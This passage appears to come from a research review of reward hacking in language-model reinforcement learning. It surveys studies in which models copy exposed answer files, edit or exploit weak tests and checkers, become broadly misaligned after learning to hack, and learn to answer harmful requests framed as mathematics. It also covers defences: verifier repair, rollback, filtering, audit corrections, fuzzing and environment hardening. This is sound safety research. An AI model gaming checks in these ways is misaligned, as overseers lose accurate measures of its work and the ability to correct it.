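| Olmo 7B, prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20b, prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, one run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
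| Olmo 7B, documents, another run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |

Most of the misalignment was concentrated in one or two tests, which differed between models. The Olmo 7B run with a 65% rate of framing a colleague had rates between 2.5% and 5.5% on the other three tests reported. The average of 12.8% was far below the first rate and more than twice each of the others.

Part of the misalignment may not have come from hacking. Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120b became more misaligned after reading the documents, before any reinforcement learning. Olmo 7B also drifted slightly towards misalignment in a control run with the loopholes closed, so its high average is harder to attribute to hacking. The evidence is clearer for Olmo 32B, which was significantly more misaligned after learning to hack than in its control run.

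The other results are mixed. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, and reports emergent misalignment from hacking. Training the model beforehand on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour didn't prevent it. In the experiment with Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, misalignment stayed near zero on tests of sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and similar behaviour. The researchers tried to provoke misalignment by telling a model that hacking was evil while continuing to reward hacking. The hacking rate dipped and recovered, and the misalignment scores didn't change. Khursheed and colleagues also found almost no severe misalignment.

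Differences between models can't fully explain the negative results, because Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b did become misaligned when the same researchers fine-tuned them directly on examples of bad behaviour. It may matter whether training presents the exploits as wrongdoing. Anthropic found that a training prompt that permits hacking reduces the misalignment that follows. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B under each of six prompts, which ranged from discouraging hacking to requesting it. The prompt had some effect on misalignment, but a less clear one than Anthropic had reported. The studies also used different models, tasks and judges, which could explain some of the conflicting results. So far, rewarded hacking has led to hacking on similar tasks much more reliably than to general misalignment.

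### Routes and starting points

All these effects depend on the model's weights, but they need different explanations. When the same word or action becomes more common in every context, shared parameters are enough to explain it. When the behaviour appears in a later stage of training or a later model, it may have come from reused data. A general habit is more plausible when the model responds to a new flaw with a method that training didn't reward.

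| Case | Where training encouraged the behaviour | Where else it appeared | Likeliest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creature words during Nerdy training | prompts with one personality | prompts without it | shared parameters |
| Creature words in GPT-5.5 | an earlier model's Nerdy prompts, and perhaps its own | a model released without the personality | reused data, perhaps with the original reward |
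| Countdown-Code puzzles | about 1.2% of demonstrations, then every puzzle | most responses to the puzzles | reused data |
| Countdown-Code to HumanEval | every puzzle | programming problems in a similar format | a habit of seeking shortcuts |
| EleutherAI's fine-tuning | every example | new kinds of exploit, mainly in GPT-OSS | a habit of seeking shortcuts |
| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b | a collection of hackable environments | some new tasks, mostly similar ones | a toolkit of tricks, with a weak habit |
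| Golechha and colleagues | every training problem | a few misalignment tests | a broader change in character, but inconsistently |
| Khursheed and colleagues, coding | every environment | mainly similar coding tasks | a toolkit of tricks or a weak habit |

Only the creature-word case began with a reward on a narrow subset of prompts. Countdown-Code began with a narrow subset of demonstrations, but the exploit was available on every puzzle during reinforcement learning. In the other experiments, researchers made most or all of the training tasks hackable so that they could study a model that had learned to hack.

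Training only on tasks with loopholes probably makes hacking spread further than it would from an exploit confined to a few tasks. In the hypothetical run, the model can learn from the 196 sound environments not to use the exploit there. When every task has a loophole, the model can't learn this or learn to tell tasks with a loophole from tasks without one, so it has less basis for limiting the behaviour to particular contexts.

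In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded GPT-OSS 20b for answering harmful requests, but only when the requests were rewritten as mathematics problems. Training also included the same requests in their original form and penalised the model for answering them. Within 60 steps, the share of test requests rewritten as mathematics problems that got a seriously harmful answer rose from 8% to 82%. The share also rose somewhat for requests rewritten as code, but hardly at all for requests in plain language or rewritten as a story.

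The condition covered half of the training prompts, far more than the Nerdy personality's share of ChatGPT responses, yet the behaviour stayed mostly inside it. One likely reason is that the model lost reward for the behaviour everywhere else, whereas mentioning a goblin in an ordinary answer reduced reward little or not at all. The two cases also differ in model, behaviour and training method, so the comparison is only suggestive.

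## Fixing a confined exploit once it is found

When a team confirms an exploit, it has to fix both the flaw that rewards the exploit and the habit the model has learned. Each of the usual repairs mainly addresses one of the two.

| Repair | What it removes | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the verifier | the reward for the exploit | the habit, until training suppresses it |
| Drop the environment | the reward in that environment | the habit, and the same flaw elsewhere |
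| Return to an earlier checkpoint | the habit, if the checkpoint is early enough | the flaw |
| Filter the model's responses | the hacks that the filter recognises | missed hacks, and habits already in the weights |

### Repairing the verifier

Repairing the verifier usually comes first, because the model can relearn an exploit as long as the verifier rewards it. But a repair made late in a run may teach the model very little. Suppose that in the four flawed environments of the hypothetical run, the model uses the exploit in 90% of rollouts and succeeds honestly in another 5%. Once the repaired verifier rejects the exploit, the pass rate drops from 95% to 5%. Only about a third of groups of eight rollouts then contain a success. In the rest, every rollout fails, so nothing discourages the exploit.

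If the model uses the exploit in 99.9% of rollouts and half of the remaining rollouts succeed, the four environments together supply one useful group about every 25 steps. If honest attempts never succeed, the repaired reward never discourages the exploit. A separate penalty for using the exploit would restore the signal, because an honest failure would then score higher than a hack.

A repair can also make the model look worse on the measure the team was watching. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that combine a request with constraints a program can check. The program does not check whether the response answers the request. When one prompt required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed, although it had answered the same request well without the constraint.

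The repaired reward adds a bonus when a response is about as likely, given only the request, as the starting model's own answers. It gives no reward to responses that are suspiciously likely, such as repeated phrases. The table shows averages over five model configurations.

| Training | Constraints satisfied (out of 100) | Response quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.0 | 4.5 |
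| Original reward | 44.9 | 3.0 |
| Repaired reward | 34.6 | 4.6 |

The repair removed more than half of the measured gain but preserved answer quality. A team judging it only by constraint satisfaction would have rejected it.

### Dropping the environment or going back

Dropping the four flawed environments is quick and removes only 2% of the prompts. But the model then never trains in those environments with a repaired verifier, where it could learn that the exploit no longer works. If it tries the exploit only when an answer file is visible, training elsewhere won't suppress the behavior. Dropping whole environments is also impractical when a flaw is as widespread as the leaked answers in Avalon-M1. Removing only the affected tasks keeps more of the training data.

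Returning to an earlier checkpoint directly removes the habit and any spread to other tasks, but it also discards legitimate learning. At the hypothetical run's usual pace, going back 150 steps lowers the mean pass rate by about 0.045, and the team has to pay to run those steps again.

An exploit grows slowly while it is rare, so a team that rolls back to just before the visible jump may get a checkpoint that already uses it in 1% of rollouts. This matters little if the repair is complete, but if part of the flaw remains, the exploit can return sooner. The team can check for the exploit by sampling the checkpoint on the affected prompts. If the model learned the exploit from demonstrations, as in Countdown-Code, the team has to go back to a model from before it was fine-tuned on them.

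There is little published evidence on rollback. In the closest example, the gradient-fingerprint experiments, Wang and colleagues stopped training before hacking became dominant, which left enough honest responses to filter and fine-tune on.

### Filtering what the model has produced

A filter that removes hacks has to use evidence from outside the flawed verifier. Khalifa and colleagues kept every demonstration that passed the model's own edited test, so they kept the hacks too. Wang and colleagues filtered responses using gradients. Some hacks still got through, but 88% of the responses they kept passed tests designed to expose the shortcut, compared with 71% for a filter based on cutting off the reasoning.

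A team can also apply a filter during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two language models, describes a grader that compares the rollouts in a group, sets the reward of confirmed hacks to zero and then recalculates the advantages. In the earlier group, where three rollouts sort a list properly, three use stored outputs and two fail, the grader would set the reward of the three that use stored outputs to zero if it confirmed the hacks.

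| Treatment of the three hacks | Advantage of an honest success | Advantage of a hack |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| Left out of the group | +0.82 | none |
| Reward set to zero | +1.29 | −0.77 |

Excluding hacked rollouts from training stops the trainer from reinforcing the hacks, while giving those rollouts zero reward makes the hacks less likely. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout the training of both MiMo models. This is encouraging, but the figure is an average over the whole run and counts only confirmed hacks. It also doesn't rule out a confined exploit, since the hypothetical one would make up only 1.8% of rollouts at full strength.

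Filtering every hack out of the training data doesn't remove a model's existing ability to hack. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on coding transcripts, half of which contained hacks. When they removed every hack from the data, the fine-tuned model still hacked about 30% of the time when a prompt encouraged it to, as often as it did before fine-tuning.

Gradient routing confines what the model learns from labelled hacks to part of its weights so that developers can remove it. It reduced the hacking rate to zero with labels for only a fifth of the hacks. Deleting the labelled examples instead would have left a dataset in which 44% of the transcripts were hacks.

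### A late fix at OpenAI

OpenAI used several of these remedies against the creature words. In March 2026, it retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured the words and filtered out training examples that contained them.

Mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4's responses fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but this doesn't show that the model had changed. Responses with that personality had contained two thirds of all mentions of "goblin". If its former users then saw the word only as often as everyone else, total mentions would fall by about two thirds even with the same weights.

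The changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. Employees noticed the creatures immediately when they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the developer prompt to suppress them. It also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction, for users who want to keep the goblins.

A prompt instruction is a reasonable fix for a harmless verbal habit, but it is weaker protection against reward hacking. The tendency to hack remains in the weights, the instruction works only where developers include it, and the model may not follow it, as happened with o3 in one of METR's tests.

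### Which flaw to repair first

Li and colleagues showed that when a team finds many flaws at once, the share of errors each accounts for in an audit of the verifier can be a poor guide to which one to fix first.

In their multiplication task, they prepared a starting model that sometimes gave either of two kinds of wrong answer, both of which the verifier accepted. One was a single string that worked on all 64 prompts, and the other was a different string for each prompt. They then compared a patch that made the verifier reject the shared string everywhere with one that made it reject all 64 prompt-specific strings. Each patch removed exactly 64 wrong pairs of prompt and answer, so the two would score the same in an audit that counted errors.

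Training at the learning rate chosen by Li and colleagues' selection rule gave a true accuracy of 98.7% with the shared string removed and 90.9% with the scattered strings removed, a gap of 8 percentage points. At three times that learning rate, the gap was 38 points (95% interval 22 to 55). The verifier's reward was high in every case, so no one could have told from the reward curve which patch was better.

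A shared mistake does more damage for two reasons. First, the starting model gave the two kinds of wrong answer with unequal probability, which left a gap of 6 points even when each prompt had its own parameters and could not influence the others. Second, when prompts do influence each other, all 64 reinforce the shared string, whereas 63 of them work against each prompt-specific string.

The second reason, sharing, mattered mainly at the higher learning rate. If the two effects add, sharing accounts for about 32 of the 38 points there, but only 2 of the 8 at the lower rate, where the interval includes zero. The 38-point figure therefore shows how large the difference can be, not its typical size. The model was also tiny, and the researchers had planted both kinds of error.

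A team can look for mistakes that the model already repeats. Suppose 100 tasks each lack a different test, another 100 share a readable answer file, and the model exploits each kind of flaw in 1% of attempts. The number of exploits is the same for both, but opening the answer file is one behaviour that earns reward on 100 tasks, so its successes reinforce one another. The shared flaw may also be easier to fix, since changing one file permission takes less work than writing 100 tests.

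### Turning audits into a correction

Sometimes a team can recognise hacks by auditing responses but can't yet repair the verifier. For such cases, Moya and colleagues propose projected audit correction, which uses a limited number of audits during training. They proved that audits are necessary because using the verifier's record alone isn't guaranteed to reduce hacks without also suppressing correct answers.

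Let g be the direction in weight space that raises the pass rate fastest, and h the direction that raises the probability of hacks fastest. Ordinary training moves along g. Subtracting a multiple of h would make hacks rarer, but because correct responses depend on the same weights, it could make them rarer too. Moya and colleagues therefore first remove the part of h that points along g:

h⊥ = h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) × g

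update = g − λ × h⊥

Here λ sets the strength of the correction. Since h⊥ is perpendicular to g, a small step along it leaves the pass rate unchanged. If the verifier accepts every correct response, the pass rate is the probability of a correct response plus the probability of a hack, so any probability the correction takes from hacks goes to correct responses.

The correction makes hacks rarer overall when

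λ × ‖h⊥‖² > g · h

The left side is the rate at which the correction makes hacks rarer, and the right side is the rate at which ordinary training makes them more common. For example, if g = (2, 0), h = (1, 0.5) and λ = 10, then h⊥ is (0, 0.5), and the condition holds because the left side is 2.5 and the right side is 2.

| Update | Change in pass rate | Change in hacks | Change in correct responses |
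|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| Subtracting 10 × h | −16 | −10.5 | −5.5 |
| Subtracting 10 × h⊥ | +4 | −0.5 | +4.5 |

These numbers are rates for a very small step, so only their signs and relative sizes matter.

To estimate h from a few labels, the team audits each accepted response with a known probability. If that probability is one quarter, the team counts each hack it finds four times to account for the hacks in responses it didn't audit. The estimate is right on average but noisy when audits are rare.

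Moya and colleagues first tested the correction on a simple choice problem with eight prompts, where correct answers, hacks and rejected answers were equally likely at the start. They chose the features so that suppressing hacks would at first suppress correct answers too. Ordinary training increased hacking, as did a penalty on large gradients that used no audits. Subtracting h reduced both hacks and correct answers at first, while the projected correction reduced hacks and increased correct answers throughout. When a fixed set of audits covered only a small share of the hacks, a version with a small neural network still ended with a high hacking rate.

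They also tested it on the digit-replacement task, where copying a hint was a hack. Each run lasted 20 rounds and used 320 responses. The table shows averages over five runs from the same starting model.

| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | none | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Subtracting h | all | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction | all | 97.2% | 1.7% |
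| Subtracting h | a quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction | a quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

With a quarter of accepted responses audited, the projected correction needed an average of only 72 audits per run. Projection improved the early results but not the final one. With full auditing, the projected correction reached 85.0% correct responses after five rounds, while subtracting h without projecting it reached 65.6%. The experiments did not test the simplest alternative, which is to set the reward of audited hacks to zero and run GRPO as usual.

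A confined exploit would be much harder to correct by auditing accepted responses than the hack in the experiment, which worked on every prompt and made up 39% of responses at the start. In the hypothetical run, the exploit first appears in about 0.02% of rollouts, or less than one per step, so auditing a quarter of accepted responses, about 500 per step, would usually find nothing.

The method allows different audit probabilities, so the team could instead audit every accepted response in flagged environments and 1% of the rest, about 100 audits per step once the exploit has spread. But a hack found in the second group would be weighted 100 times as heavily, so a single one could dominate the update. The guarantee also covers only totals over all prompts, so the gain in correct responses could come from sound environments while the model keeps failing in the flawed ones.

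### Testing verifiers before training

It takes less work to find a flaw before the model learns to exploit it. Fuzzing is a standard way to test software by feeding it many deliberately awkward inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to verifiers for mathematics, tool calls and code.

A program altered completions in specific ways, for example by adding a contradictory answer or changing a value in a tool call. Two verifiers then judged each completion, one with deliberate bugs and one with stricter rules. Whenever the buggy verifier accepted a completion that the stricter one rejected, Ray had a possible exploit to inspect. He then added checks, one at a time, to the buggy verifiers.

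| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted at first | Accepted after each added check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 100 of 120 | marked final answer: 28; no contradictions: 28; tighter numerical comparison: 0 |
| Tool calls | 437 of 500 | tool name: 374; argument values: 187; extra fields: 124; duplicate keys: 62; exact format: 0 |
| Code | 55 of 100 | return values instead of printed text: 26; hidden tests: 0 |

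The contribution of each check depends on the order, so the contradiction check might have caught something if it had come first.

Ray also tested existing software. The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the right number appeared in the text without a properly marked final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 and still accepted all 40 correct answers, but it could read only 76 of the 100 responses, while math-verify could read 90, so it might reject correct answers in other formats. A third tool, which checks the structure of tool calls, rejected all 80 wrong examples, but only because it couldn't read any of them.

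The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because Ray planted the bugs and built the stricter verifiers to catch them. He also used simple search and a table of probabilities instead of training a language model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) gives some evidence that testing verifiers before training can identify the dangerous ones. It measured how far several deliberately weakened verifiers departed from the truth, then trained models against them. Models hacked the verifiers that accepted too much. Training against one of these led to lower true reward than exact grading in every repeated run, and models hacked a second even more.

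### Hardening environments

Fuzzing a verifier won't reveal an answer file elsewhere in the environment. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models released in 2024 and 2025 on multi-step tasks, such as analysing logs and speeding up programs. Its ordinary environments had weaknesses common in public benchmarks. In one task, o3 had to find certain entries in a large log. It came across an index containing the answers and copied them in two tool calls, while an honest solution takes about eight.

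Thaman tried four ways to harden the environments, first separately and then together.

| Protection | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or markers | 5.2% |
| Checks on intermediate steps | 4.4% |
| Restricted file access | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the model's reach, with strict parsing | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Together, the measures reduced the share of runs with an exploit by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%. This was slightly better than if each measure had removed its usual share independently, which would have left exploits in 1.3% of runs. The share of tasks solved fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%, which suggests that the protections seldom interfered with honest work.

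The exact size of the reduction is less certain. The 13 models' individual rates average about 4.6%, not 6.5%, so the comparison may have used a different mix of tasks. Thaman also identified exploits by applying fixed rules to the logs, so some models may have switched to new kinds of exploit that the rules missed.

The tests used finished models, so they don't show how much hardening would reduce hacking during training. An exploit that appears in 6.5% of rollouts would show up in 42% of groups of eight. One that survives in only 0.8% of rollouts would still show up in about 6% of groups, often enough for the trainer to reinforce it, so hardening can delay an exploit a good deal without preventing it.

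Repeated testing may find exploits that a fixed list of protections doesn't cover. Before training, the MiMo team had agents search its environments for exploits, fixed the ones they found, and repeated the search. The team also audited rollouts throughout the run, because a model can discover shortcuts that the earlier search missed.

### What a false alarm costs

A large, sudden improvement can look like a hack, so the environments flagged by mistake tend to be those where the model has learned most. Suppose a team flags ten environments in the hypothetical run, but only four are flawed. In the other six, the model has raised its pass rate by 0.50 without hacking. Those gains add 6 × 0.005 × 0.50 = 0.015 to the mean pass rate, as much as 50 steps of ordinary learning across the whole run.

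Dropping the six sound environments wouldn't erase these skills immediately, but the model would stop practicing them and might forget part of what it had learned. Rolling back to a checkpoint from before the improvement would remove it immediately, along with everything the model had learned in other environments during those steps.

Penalising suspected hacks can do even more harm. If the three suspicious rollouts in the sorting example were correct solutions that used an unusual method, setting their reward to zero would change their advantage from +0.58 to −0.77, and training would discourage a method that works. Leaving uncertain cases out of the group avoids this.

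The easiest way to handle an unconfirmed alarm is to suspend the flagged environments and read a few accepted responses from each, which is enough to reveal an exploit that has spread. Suspending all ten flagged environments removes 5% of the prompts during the audit. The six sound environments can then return with little or no loss.
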